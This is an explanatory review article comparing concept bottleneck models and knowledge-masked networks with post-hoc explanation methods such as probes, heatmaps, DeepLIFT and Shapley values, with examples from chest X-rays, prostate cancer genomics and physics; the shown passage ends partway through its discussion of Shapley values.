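# Building prior knowledge into an encoder or explaining a black-box model afterwards: which gives more interpretable representations?

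## What exactly is being compared?

An encoder is the part of a machine-learning model that turns raw input, such as the pixels of an image, into a list of numbers, called a representation, from which later parts of the model make a prediction. In an ordinary neural network, nobody chooses what these numbers stand for; they result from training, which adjusts millions of weights until the predictions come out right. People who want to understand the representation can use prior knowledge, meaning what they knew about the subject before training, to fix what parts of it stand for while the model learns, or they can leave training alone and explain the finished model. Researchers in medicine, biology, astronomy and language modelling have tried both, and they disagree about which gives the more interpretable representation. Part of the disagreement is over evidence, and much of it is over what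 "interpretable" means.

### Two ways to read a chest X-ray

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, used 40,083 chest X-rays and their written reports from MIMIC-CXR, a public hospital dataset. They trained several models to assign six labels: pneumonia, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), cardiac failure, suspicious malignancy, and no relevant finding. One model, the standard image network InceptionV3, predicted the labels directly from pixels. The others were concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then predict the answer from them. In these models, an encoder estimated the probability of each of eleven findings that a radiologist might write in a report, such as a mass, an enlarged heart or opacities, and a second stage predicted the labels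 from those eleven probabilities alone.

Here, a concept is a property that people can name and recognise, tied to some variable in the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a pair: the variable the model computes with, and the description a person reads. The definition is useful because the description may not match the variable, as when a variable labelled "enlarged heart" responds to something else.

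The network that goes straight from pixels to labels is a black box. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, point out that the term covers both a model whose owner keeps it secret and a model too complicated to understand. The X-ray network is a black box only in the second sense. Anyone with the file can read every weight in it and still not understand why the network labeled one patient's image "pneumonia".

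### From built-in to post-hoc

In the built-in approach, designers use prior knowledge during training to assign meanings to parts of the representation. A post-hoc explanation is made afterwards, for a model trained without regard to being explained. For the direct X-ray network, it could be a heatmap that colours the pixels that most influence the label, or a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a concept such as "enlarged heart" from the network's representation.

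Many systems fall between these two approaches. Even the two-stage X-ray models do, because Rafferty and colleagues started with an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and then trained it further on the eleven findings. Much of what the encoder computes was therefore learned before training included any radiologist's terms. Madsen and colleagues take a stricter approach and put concepts into their language model from the start of training, because they argue that later fine-tuning restructures an existing representation and so gives weaker guarantees.

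Other groups leave the encoder unchanged. *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) describes a system for judging whether lung nodules are malignant. It uses two frozen encoders that other teams had trained on CT scans. Eight linear readouts convert each encoder's output into values for eight attributes that radiologists use to describe nodules. An additive classifier then predicts malignancy from those values and the nodule's size, so every prediction passes through the radiologists' vocabulary, even though that vocabulary played no part in training the encoders.

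*DDxBasis* (2026) is closer to the post-hoc end. It also adds a concept layer to a frozen image encoder, but uses no concept labels. The layer learns its own concepts and regroups them into axes with two poles. A vision-language model (one that handles both images and text) proposes names for them, and medical knowledge enters at this step.

These cases differ in how early human knowledge enters and in whether the prediction must depend on it. The lung-nodule system brings the knowledge in late but makes the prediction depend on it. A heatmap also comes late, but the prediction does not depend on it. Advocates of the built-in approach often talk about how early the knowledge enters when their arguments rely on the prediction depending on it.

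The distinction also blurs because a model that is transparent by construction may still need explaining after training. Nobody can take in a decision tree with thousands of branches, for example. Sokol and Vogt note that an algorithm can extract a few short rules from such a tree, and that rules taken directly from the tree's structure are true to it. A post-hoc explanation is therefore not necessarily an approximation.

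### Three standards inside one word

When someone calls a model interpretable, they may have any of three claims in mind.

*Causal faithfulness* means that the explanation correctly predicts what happens when the model's variables change. If an explanation attributes most of a malignancy score to "mass", lowering "mass" inside the model should lower the score by about that much. *Semantic faithfulness* means that the human label correctly describes what a variable encodes, so that "mass" rises when the image shows a mass and not when it comes from, say, the scanner used in the cancer ward. Both terms come from Madsen and colleagues, who give formal conditions for each. *Usefulness* means that people do a task better with the explanation than without it.

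One of the two-stage X-ray models, XpertXAI, feeds its eleven probabilities into a decision tree, then shows the doctor the two findings with the highest probabilities. Those may not be the findings the tree used to reach its prediction. For one patient with a mass at the hilum, where the airways and vessels enter the lung, XpertXAI predicted malignancy and displayed "mass" and "opacities". A newer model from the same group, XpertCausal, ranks each finding by its contribution to the diagnosis. For the same image, it displayed "mass" and "irregular hilum/mediastinum", which is what the report described. XpertXAI's explanation can therefore fail the causal standard even though the model has knowledge built into it and its concept labels may be accurate.

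XpertCausal does better there, because its ranking comes from the same equations as its diagnosis. This doesn't guarantee that its variables match their names. The encoder that both models share recognises an enlarged heart fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.87, but reaches only 0.73 for irregular hilum or mediastinum. (AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) So a doctor could learn correctly which variable moved the diagnosis, but under a name that fits it only loosely. Some of the mismatch may come from the reference labels, which a program extracted from the reports by matching phrases.

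A probe can also fail in the opposite way. It may read "enlarged heart" accurately from the direct network's representation even though the network never uses that information to reach a diagnosis. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises much of the field for implying that a model has a concept when researchers have shown only that a probe predicts a label.

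An explanation can be useful without proof that it is faithful in either sense. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, asked radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays with help from an AI score. They randomly assigned the radiologists to see either the score alone or the score with a heatmap. The heatmap group was 4.7 percentage points more accurate (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). This result concerns the radiologists' performance and leaves open how closely the heatmap tracked the network's computation. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, think that this is acceptable. They observe that human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgment, and that other people rely on those reasons anyway.

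A convincing explanation can feel the same as a helpful one. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians and found that half of them trusted false AI diagnoses across the explanation methods offered. A review of the clinical literature, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found that trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments and diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies. Higher trust helps only when the AI is right, so the performance count is the relevant measure of usefulness.

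Keeping the standards separate also helps settle some disputes that would otherwise stay unresolved. Concept variables often carry information beyond the concept they are named after, a problem known as leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that when the concept list is incomplete, it is unclear under which definition leakage makes a model less interpretable, so most complaints about it are unfalsifiable. This criticism is fair if interpretability has a single vague definition. With separate standards, we can test the complaints against each one. For example, a leaky variable can fully pass the causal test even though its label describes only part of what it encodes.

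### The physicists' proposal

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, draw the distinction differently. They call a model interpretable to the extent that a person can follow, at least roughly, what happens inside it between input and output. Explainability is the ability to map that understanding onto existing knowledge in the relevant science. Each can be intrinsic, when designers build it into the model, or post-hoc, when analysts extract it from an existing model.

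The X-ray case includes all four combinations. The equation XpertCausal uses to combine findings into a diagnosis provides intrinsic interpretability, and the radiologist's table of which findings go with which disease provides intrinsic explainability. Fitting a simple formula to the black box's behaviour around one image gives some post-hoc interpretability. Someone who also recognises the influential region as the hilum, and knows what an abnormal hilum suggests, has a post-hoc explanation in the physicists' sense.

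On this view, a model can be interpretable without being explainable. For example, cosmologists use short empirical formulas to describe how dark matter is spread through a halo, the cloud of it around a galaxy. They know how each parameter changes the curve but cannot say why the curve has that shape. Gambhir and colleagues say that a model generally cannot be explainable without being interpretable, since one has to pick out some component or behaviour of the model before relating it to anything known.

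Unlike semantic faithfulness, the proposal covers whether a correct label connects to any theory. But it does not treat usefulness separately, and its terms conflict with common usage, in which "interpretability" often refers to built-in methods and "explainability" to post-hoc ones. Other definitions bias the comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines interpretability as the extent to which a human can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. Under this definition, no heatmap or other separate explanation can make a model more interpretable, however well it works.

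### Interpretable to whom?

Sokol and Vogt object that every notion of interpretability assumes an observer, whom authors usually leave unspecified or take to be an expert. A radiologist, for example, would understand "irregular hilum" much better than a patient would. Even simple models can mislead people. Sokol and Vogt cite a study in which users shown a decision tree tended to pick the feature at its root as the most important, which is not necessarily right. In physics, Gambhir and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their own ranking of models by interpretability is subjective.

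The objection counts against the built-in approach because an explanation that comes straight from the model's structure is harder to adapt to different readers. A post-hoc tool can produce a picture for one reader and a sentence for another. With a built-in model, the designers' choice of concepts determines who the explanations are for. In the X-ray work, a single radiologist defined both the concepts and the table of links.

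Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, accept the objection and define interpretability relative to a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. A model is interpretable for that user if each concept means the same thing in the model as it does to the user, the output depends only on those concepts, and the rule connecting concepts to output is simple enough to follow. A rule with a thousand conditions fails the last requirement, even if every condition is a familiar word.

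How much interpretability depends on the person varies with the standard used to judge it. Usefulness differs from person to person, and so does whether a label is right, because people mean different things by the same term. Causal faithfulness depends least on the person. Once an explanation yields a specific prediction about how changing "mass" will affect the malignancy score, whether that prediction is correct doesn't depend on who tests it.

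### What a fair comparison needs

Few published comparisons test the two approaches on equal terms. In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) compared XpertXAI with three post-hoc methods, LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, which all produce heatmaps of the influential regions of an image. They scored XpertXAI on 3,590 X-rays from one dataset, by whether it named the findings in the written report. They scored the heatmaps on 921 X-rays from another dataset, by overlap with boxes that radiologists had drawn, so the two sets of scores have no common scale. A radiologist also rated all the methods on the same 60 images, from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). The heatmaps mostly got 0, while XpertXAI did very well. This is the most informative comparison in the paper, but it rests on one person's judgment, and it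 is probably easier to recognise the word "mass" as relevant than a coloured patch.

A fair comparison needs the same data, task and training labels on both sides. In the 2026 X-ray study, the two-stage models beat the direct network at diagnosis, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.80 against 0.68, but their encoder was also trained on eleven extra labels per image. A direct network trained on the same labels as a side task might close some of the gap. The lung-nodule study is closer to a fair comparison because its black-box comparator is a simple classifier that uses the same frozen representation, but only the concept side was trained on the radiologists' attributes.

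The measure must also favour neither side. Checking whether an explanation contains the radiologist's terms favours a model trained to output those terms. Rafferty and colleagues also check how well the links inside each model agree with the radiologist's table. XpertCausal's design forbids links that the table rules out, so their average weight is exactly zero, compared with 0.09 in a version that learned its links from data. Better measures test both approaches on criteria that neither was built to satisfy, such as how well a person given the explanation predicts the model's next output, or how often they catch its mistakes.

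The comparison also has to establish where any benefit comes from. XpertCausal reached an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.763 for the version with learned links, and the paper attributes the gain to the radiologist's knowledge. However, the radiologist's table permits only 21 of the 66 possible links between findings and labels, and a model with fewer links is less able to fit noise, whichever links they are. A randomised control would separate the two explanations by keeping 21 links, shuffling which findings they join to which labels, and retraining the model. If the shuffled model did as well, the benefit would have come from the restriction rather than the radiologist's knowledge. Post-hoc methods need a similar control, with random parts in place of learned ones. Hatherley and colleagues, who defend these methods, acknowledge a study in which the methods produced reassuring explanations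 for untrained models.

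## How is knowledge built into an encoder during training?

Designers must restrict training if they want certain units of an encoder to represent known concepts. They can delete connections so that a unit receives only certain inputs, train a unit to match human-supplied labels, or add penalties that discourage some solutions without ruling them out. Many models combine these methods.

### Connection masks

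In one layer of an ordinary network, each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Together, the weights in the layer form a matrix, W. To build in knowledge, designers create a mask: a second matrix of the same size, M, with a 1 wherever a database lists a link and a 0 everywhere else. They multiply the two matrices entry by entry (written ∘), so that the layer computes

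y = f((M ∘ W)ᵀx + b)

where x is the input, b is a set of adjustable constants and f is the nonlinear function. Any weight that meets a 0 in the mask has no effect on the output, so training cannot use it.

A pathway is a set of genes that work together on some process in the cell, such as repairing DNA. Suppose four genes have measured values x = (2, 1, 0, 3), and a database assigns genes 1 and 2 to pathway A and genes 3 and 4 to pathway B. The table shows a full set of weights, with those the mask keeps in bold.

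| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured value | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Weight to pathway A | **0.5** | **1** | 2 | 1 |
| Weight to pathway B | 1 | −1 | **1** | **0.5** |

If we leave out b and f, pathway A has an activity of 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2, and pathway B has an activity of 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If we remove the mask and allow every connection, A rises to 5 and B to 2.5. Gene 4, which isn't in pathway A, contributes 3 of A's 5. Training could also swap the two units' incoming and outgoing weights without changing the model's predictions, so a unit's name need not match the pathway it represents.

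The mask fixes which genes feed into each unit, but training sets the strength and sign of each remaining link. Training can therefore set a link to zero even if the gene is central to the pathway, or make links negative, so that the value of "pathway A" falls when its genes become more active. The mask guarantees that a unit depends only on genes in its pathway, but the unit may not measure what a biologist would mean by the pathway's activity.

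The best-known network of this kind is P-NET, described in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (2021). Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues trained it to tell primary prostate tumours from metastatic ones that had stopped responding to hormone-lowering treatment. They had genetic data from 1,013 tumours, 333 of them resistant. For each gene, the input records whether the tumour has a mutation, extra copies or a deletion, and each gene unit receives only that gene's three inputs. The gene units feed into five layers of pathway units, ordered from narrow processes to broad ones. Every link follows Reactome, a public database of pathways that biologists curate by hand.

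The resulting network has about 71,000 weights. Fully connecting the same units would require more than 270 million, far too many to estimate from a thousand tumours. As with the radiologist's table of links, any benefit could come from having fewer weights rather than from the knowledge, a question covered in the later discussion of biology.

P-NET also has a small output unit on each hidden layer and averages these units' outputs to get the final prediction. A pathway in a lower layer can therefore affect the prediction directly, as well as through the broader processes it belongs to.

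A hard mask makes the database's gaps permanent. If Reactome lacks a link, P-NET cannot learn it, however strongly the tumour data support it, and Elmarakeby and colleagues acknowledge that the model depends on the quality of the annotations. In *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (2025), Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues reviewed 86 papers on networks like this. They describe a trade-off in which a masked network can represent fewer functions than a dense one, but ideally those functions suit the biological system better. One remedy is to add more knowledge. In *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework* (2026), Glettig, Zhou and colleagues rebuilt P-NET with an optional layer that links genes to the transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off) that regulate them. They took these links from a second database, CollecTRI,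 because Reactome's pathway hierarchy did not supply them.

### Concept bottlenecks

Masks are less helpful for images because a bone spur's position varies between X-rays, so no database could list which pixels belong to it. Designers of concept bottleneck models instead train the encoder on many examples labelled with the concepts.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues studied the design on two tasks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One was grading the severity of knee arthritis, with 36,369 examples and ten concepts that radiologists use for grading, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was identifying 200 species of bird from 11,788 photographs, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Their method works with almost any network. It resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and trains those units to match the concept labels.

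The encoder g maps an image x to concept estimates ĉ = g(x), and a second stage, the predictor f, maps those estimates to an answer ŷ = f(ĉ). The concept loss measures how far ĉ is from the concept labels, and the task loss measures how far ŷ is from the right answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to use these losses.

- In *independent* training, the encoder learns from the concept labels, and the predictor learns separately from the true concept values. The two parts meet only when training is over, so the predictor has never seen the encoder's mistakes.
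- In *sequential* training, the encoder learns first. The predictor then learns from the encoder's estimates, and can learn to rely less on a concept that the encoder recognises badly.
- In *joint* training, both parts learn at once by minimising task loss + λ × concept loss. Errors in the final answer now change the encoder too.

The number λ sets how closely a concept unit must match its label. Suppose a radiologist gave an X-ray a bone-spur score of 1, and the task loss would fall by 0.1 if the encoder output 1.5 instead. With squared error, the concept loss would rise by 0.25. If λ is 1, the total loss would rise, so training avoids the change. If λ is 0.01, the weighted concept loss rises by only 0.0025, so the total loss falls and training pushes the "bone spur" unit away from the radiologist's score. As λ approaches zero, the result is an ordinary network with no concepts. When λ is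 very large, joint training behaves like sequential training.

In Koh and colleagues' knee X-ray experiments, the concept units trained with λ = 0.01 aligned so poorly with their labels that substituting the true concept values made the predicted grades slightly less accurate. They used λ = 1 for their main knee model.

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knees. Sequential and joint models had a typical error of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 3, against 0.44 for an ordinary network. It did reduce accuracy on birds, where the ordinary network got the species wrong 17.5% of the time, the joint model 20%, and the independent and sequential models 24%. Koh and colleagues attribute the joint model's advantage over the other two bottleneck models to its freedom to adjust the concepts.

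Despite that freedom, the joint bird model's concept error was slightly lower than the others', at 3.1% against 3.4%. But concept error is a coarse measure, because it only counts whether the model was right about each attribute, such as whether a wing is black. The sequential and joint bird models pass the predictor a raw score for each attribute. This score can vary a great deal without making the attribute prediction wrong, and that extra variation is one way leakage can occur.

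A concept bottleneck therefore assigns each unit a concept label to train towards and computes the prediction only from those units. It does not fix how the encoder recognises each concept or, under joint training, how far a unit drifts from its label.

### Concept embeddings and side channels

Concept bottlenecks tend to lose accuracy when the concept list leaves out something the task requires. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) points out that a simple predictor can also lower accuracy. Suppose the right answer is "yes" only when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts contain everything needed, but no weighted sum of them gives the right answer in all four cases. Designers have responded by letting more information reach the predictor.

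Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replaced the single number for each concept with a list of numbers, called an embedding. For each image and each concept, their encoder produces two embeddings, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and estimates from the pair the probability p that the concept is present. The predictor receives the mixture

c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

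For example, if c⁺ = (1, 3), c⁻ = (0, −1) and p = 0.75, the predictor receives (0.75, 2). A person who can see that the concept is present sets p to 1, and the predictor receives (1, 3). Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prepared the model for such corrections by replacing p with the true value a quarter of the time during training.

The embeddings recovered the lost accuracy. On an artificial task with deliberately incomplete concepts, the model was up to 45 percentage points more accurate than ordinary concept bottlenecks. On celebrity photographs, with only six concepts for 256 classes, it was about 5 points more accurate than a network trained without concepts.

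It's debatable whether this model still has a bottleneck. Debot and Marra count the embeddings as a side channel, a route by which information reaches the predictor without passing through the concepts. This fits the design better than Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' argument that all information flows through the concepts because the concept labels supervise the whole embedding. The labels constrain only the probability p, and many different pairs of embeddings give the same p. In Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' own plots, the embeddings for "has white wings" also group birds of the same type together among birds with white wings, which suggests that the embeddings carry information beyond the concept they are named for.

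Other designers add a side channel, a set of unlabelled units that feed the predictor alongside the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* lists several published models that have one. Koh and colleagues suggested the idea in 2020 for cases where the concept list is incomplete. They noted that its main drawback is that the side channel may also encode "bone spur", so editing the "bone spur" unit no longer removes the concept's effect on the prediction.

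Debot and Marra measured how much a model uses its side channel by replacing the channel's content with something that doesn't depend on the input and counting how often the prediction stayed the same. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, sometimes even when the concepts contained everything the task needed. They then added a penalty for any difference between predictions with and without the side channel. In a model that judged whether a celebrity looked young, this penalty moved most of the predictor's weight from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair, while accuracy barely changed (84.75% with the penalty, 84.94% without). But on tasks where the predictor is too simple for the concepts it receives, they found that a model could be accurate or rely on its concepts, but not both.

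*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a cruder method, switching off the whole side channel at random during training so that the model learns to predict without it where it can. Users can also switch it off after training to get predictions from the concepts alone. Debot and Marra also tested random switching and found that it reduced reliance on the side channel less than their penalty did.

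### Soft constraints

Debot and Marra's penalty is a soft constraint because it discourages use of the side channel without removing it. Designers can also penalize the links in a connection mask rather than remove them.

In the four-gene example, we could replace each 0 in the mask with 0.1. Gene 4, with a weight of 1, would then add 0.1 × 1 × 3 = 0.3 to pathway A, for a total of 2.3. Training can strengthen this link if the data strongly support it. The designer also has to penalise large weights, because otherwise training could raise gene 4's weight to 10, which would cancel the mask's 0.1 and let the gene contribute the full 3.

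A simpler option is to drop the mask, leave every weight free, and penalize unlisted links, for example by adding a fixed multiple of each one's squared weight to the loss. Training then keeps an unlisted link only if it improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The unit called "pathway A" comes to represent mostly the genes of pathway A, plus any others whose links survive training. This makes the label looser but more accurate when the database is incomplete, and a biologist can check the surviving unlisted links for connections the database may be missing.

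Penalties can also encode knowledge that isn't a list of links. Selby and colleagues cite a model whose loss function includes physical laws about energy. A later section covers the benefits and problems of training with equations.

Designers can also tie only part of a representation to known quantities. *Incorporating Domain Knowledge for Learning Interpretable Features* (Melchior, 2022) describes encoders in which some numbers must match quantities that scientists have already recorded for each example, while the rest can encode whatever else is in the data. Melchior cites earlier work that applied this to galaxy images.

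Some of the free numbers capture noise, and others capture facts that don't matter for the task, such as the angle from which we see a galaxy. A few may reflect something that scientists have not yet described, which is the main reason to leave them free. To find out what a number captures, a researcher can change it while holding the others fixed, turn the representation back into an image and look at what changed. So even in an encoder with built-in knowledge, part of the representation needs a post-hoc explanation. That part can be large. Melchior notes that representations like these often contain hundreds of numbers, while people can keep only about seven items in mind at once.

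Tying one number to a quantity doesn't stop the free numbers from encoding it too. If the first number must equal a galaxy's brightness, the fortieth may still vary with brightness, and a later layer may use the fortieth. This is the side-channel problem again, and it needs the same kind of test, which is to change the tied number and check whether the prediction changes.

### Where the knowledge comes from

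All these methods need someone or something to supply the knowledge. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottlenecks, separates two tasks that earlier work often treated as one. The first is deciding which concepts to use and what they mean, and the second is connecting each concept to patterns in the data. The knowledge for each task can come from a different source, and either task can go wrong separately.

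**Experts** can do both jobs. In the knee study, radiologists had already scored the ten concepts on each X-ray and used those scores in grading. The main drawback is that someone qualified has to spend time on every example. Koh and colleagues argue that this can still be worthwhile in medicine, where asking a doctor a few more questions about a scan they're already reading may be cheaper than finding another patient. Their sequential knee model matched an ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. The bird models had no such advantage, so the savings depend on the task.

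Experts also disagree with each other. *Knowledge-Informed Machine Learning for Cancer Diagnosis and Prognosis* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which expert review changed the recorded lymph-node status of 24% of patients. An encoder trained on one expert's labels learns that expert's labeling habits along with the concept. In the knee study, most of the concept scores came from a single radiologist.

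Labels from non-experts can be even noisier. The bird attributes were so unreliable that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". This removes a lot of noise, but the "black wings" unit is now trained to predict a fact about the species rather than the individual bird, even when the photograph hides the wings. An encoder could do well by recognising the species first and then outputting its usual attributes, which is the reverse of the reasoning that the bottleneck is supposed to show.

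**Databases** require little work from the user, who can download Reactome and turn it into a mask without labelling any tumours. But they reflect the priorities of the decades of research behind them. Biologists have studied some genes far more than others, so those genes appear in more pathways. Databases also describe cells in general, and a tumour may have rewired the process in question. Finally, a database names the unit and lists its inputs, which is only the first of Knab and colleagues' two jobs. No one has measured "DNA repair" in each tumour to check that the unit tracks it.

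**Vision-language models** can supply labels when human labels aren't available. In a common method, a language model first lists features that would help identify each class. A vision-language model such as CLIP, which converts images and phrases into vectors in a shared space, then scores each image against each phrase by how closely their vectors point in the same direction. This scores a whole dataset on hundreds of concepts without human annotation.

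These scores reduce the cost of annotation, but they transfer the problem to another black box. A concept called "striped tail" now means whatever CLIP associates with that phrase, which may include the backgrounds common in photographs of striped animals. Knab and colleagues note that this approach may only replace the need for annotations with a need for a vision-language model that already covers the subject. That may be reasonable for everyday photographs, but in a specialist field an expert would still have to check a sample of the labels, which brings back some of the annotation cost.

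Other designers name the concepts only after an algorithm has found them, as in DDxBasis. No one needs to know the right concepts in advance, but the algorithm can return hundreds or thousands of patterns, and the names are themselves post-hoc explanations.

### What remains unexplained after training

Naming a network's units doesn't show how much each one affects the output. In the four-gene example, suppose the final score is 0.2 × A + 2 × B. Pathway A is more active (2 against 1.5) but contributes only 0.4 to the score, while B contributes 3. This is easy to see with only two weights. P-NET has thousands of named units in several nonlinear layers, with an output attached to each layer, so nobody can work out a unit's influence by looking at the weights.

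Elmarakeby and colleagues therefore used DeepLIFT, a post-hoc method that compares the network's output for a tumour with its output for a reference input and divides the difference among the units in a layer. They added up each unit's share across the test tumours and ranked the units by the size of the total. The ranking drew their attention to MDM4, a gene with a poorly understood role in resistance to treatment. When they disabled MDM4 in prostate cancer cells in the laboratory, the cells grew much less. In *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer*, Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues (2023) treat post-hoc methods as necessary for tracing which parts of a network affected a prediction, even when the network's structure mirrors biology. Glettig and colleagues' 2026 version still needs a post-hoc method, but uses Integrated Gradients instead of DeepLIFT.

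The rankings have the weaknesses of post-hoc explanation and others that come from the mask. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) retrained P-NET 50 times, changing only the random starting weights. The networks predicted about equally well, but the importance of many units changed. In the two highest layers, the unit that ranked first in the published network ranked second in the retrained ones.

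Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET on artificial data in which every input predicted the answer perfectly, so any differences in importance had to come from the network's wiring. Some units still scored much higher than others, consistently across repeated runs. On the real data, importance scores rose with the number of units that could feed information into a unit through any path, even though Elmarakeby and colleagues had already adjusted the scores of units with unusually many direct links. A pathway can therefore look important partly because it is well studied. After Esser-Skala and Fortelny corrected for this by comparing scores with those from networks trained on shuffled labels, MDM4 still appeared important, but TP53, one of the most studied genes in cancer, did not.

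The mask makes it easy to give a biological name to whatever ranks highly. When Glettig and colleagues trained their version to predict mutations in TP53, the top pathways in the first layer included a response to DNA damage that depends on TP53's protein, as a biologist would expect. "Trafficking of AMPA receptors", which concerns signalling between nerve cells, ranked third. Its high rank may reflect a gene it shares with a more relevant pathway or may be an accident of training, and the name alone isn't enough to tell which.

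A concept bottleneck with a linear predictor shows how much each concept contributed to the answer, but the layers that produce the concepts are as opaque as those of any other network. The knee model's encoder was a standard image network, pretrained and then adjusted. A radiologist can see that it gave the joint space a high score for narrowing, but not which features of the image led to that score. Knab and colleagues give the example of an encoder that predicts "outdoors" because it has detected grass. High accuracy on the concept labels doesn't rule this out, because the test images may contain the same correlations as the training images. To find out which image features a concept score depends on, someone would have to apply a heatmap or another post-hoc method to that score.

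Sometimes the layers above the concepts are also hard to follow. The knee model's grade depended only on ten named concepts, but its predictor was a small three-layer network, so no one could read off how it combined them. Debot and Marra point out the opposite problem in a linear predictor attached to a large side channel, where the formula is simple but the most important terms may have no names.

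## How is a trained model explained afterwards, and do the explanations pass control tests?

Designers who build knowledge into an encoder still use post-hoc methods to explain the rest of it, so both approaches depend on how reliable those methods are. Reliability is hard to check because nobody knows the right explanation of a large network in advance, but researchers can test a method on a case where they know there is nothing to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time reported brain activity that predicted the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar check for neural networks, which is to apply the explanation method to a network with random weights and see whether it still produces a plausible explanation. If it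 does, the plausibility of an explanation is no evidence that the method has found something the trained network learned. The explanation may still be right, but it needs other support.

### Feature attribution

A feature attribution method scores how much each input contributed to one prediction. Several of these methods, including SHAP, estimate Shapley values, which come from a 1953 game theory result about dividing a group's winnings among its members. These methods treat the inputs as the members and the prediction as the winnings.

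The calculation starts with every input at a baseline value that stands for "missing", then switches the inputs to their real values one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in the output at its turn. Because the credit depends on the order, the method averages over all possible orders. If N is the set of all d inputs, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their real values, the score of input i is

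φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i.

Take the model f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), with a baseline of zero for both inputs.

| Order | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) = 1 | f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) = 2 |
| x₂ first | f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 2 | f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

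The scores always add up to the gap between the prediction and the output at the baseline, which is 3 here. In an example from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), the scores for one person's predicted salary add up to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction.

Even when calculated exactly, an input's Shapley value can differ from the effect of removing that input. Setting x₁ back to 0 lowers f from 3 to 1, a drop of 2, but the Shapley value of x₁ is 1.5. This is because removing either input loses the whole x₁x₂ term, while the Shapley values split that term between the two inputs.

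The scores also depend on the baseline. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) reports that the standard practice is to use zero for every input. If the baseline in the example were (1, 0) instead, x₁ would get a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 2. An input that equals its baseline scores zero, however much the model depends on it. With a black image as the baseline, for instance, the black pixels that reveal a collapsed lung on an X-ray would score zero.

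A more serious problem is that, to calculate v(S), the method has to run the model on mixtures of real and replaced values, which may be unlike anything in the model's training data. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) shows a handwritten digit whose missing pixels are filled in from other data, producing jumbled images that don't look like real handwriting. Mixing values this way is justified only if the inputs are independent, but neighbouring pixels depend on each other.

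Training doesn't constrain what a model outputs for these mixtures. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, so that only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. A second model could output 100 at (1, 0) and still make the same predictions as f on every real case. In that model, x₁ gets a credit of 100 when it goes first and 2 when it goes second, which average to a score of 51. The score of x₂ is −48, so the two scores still add up to 3.

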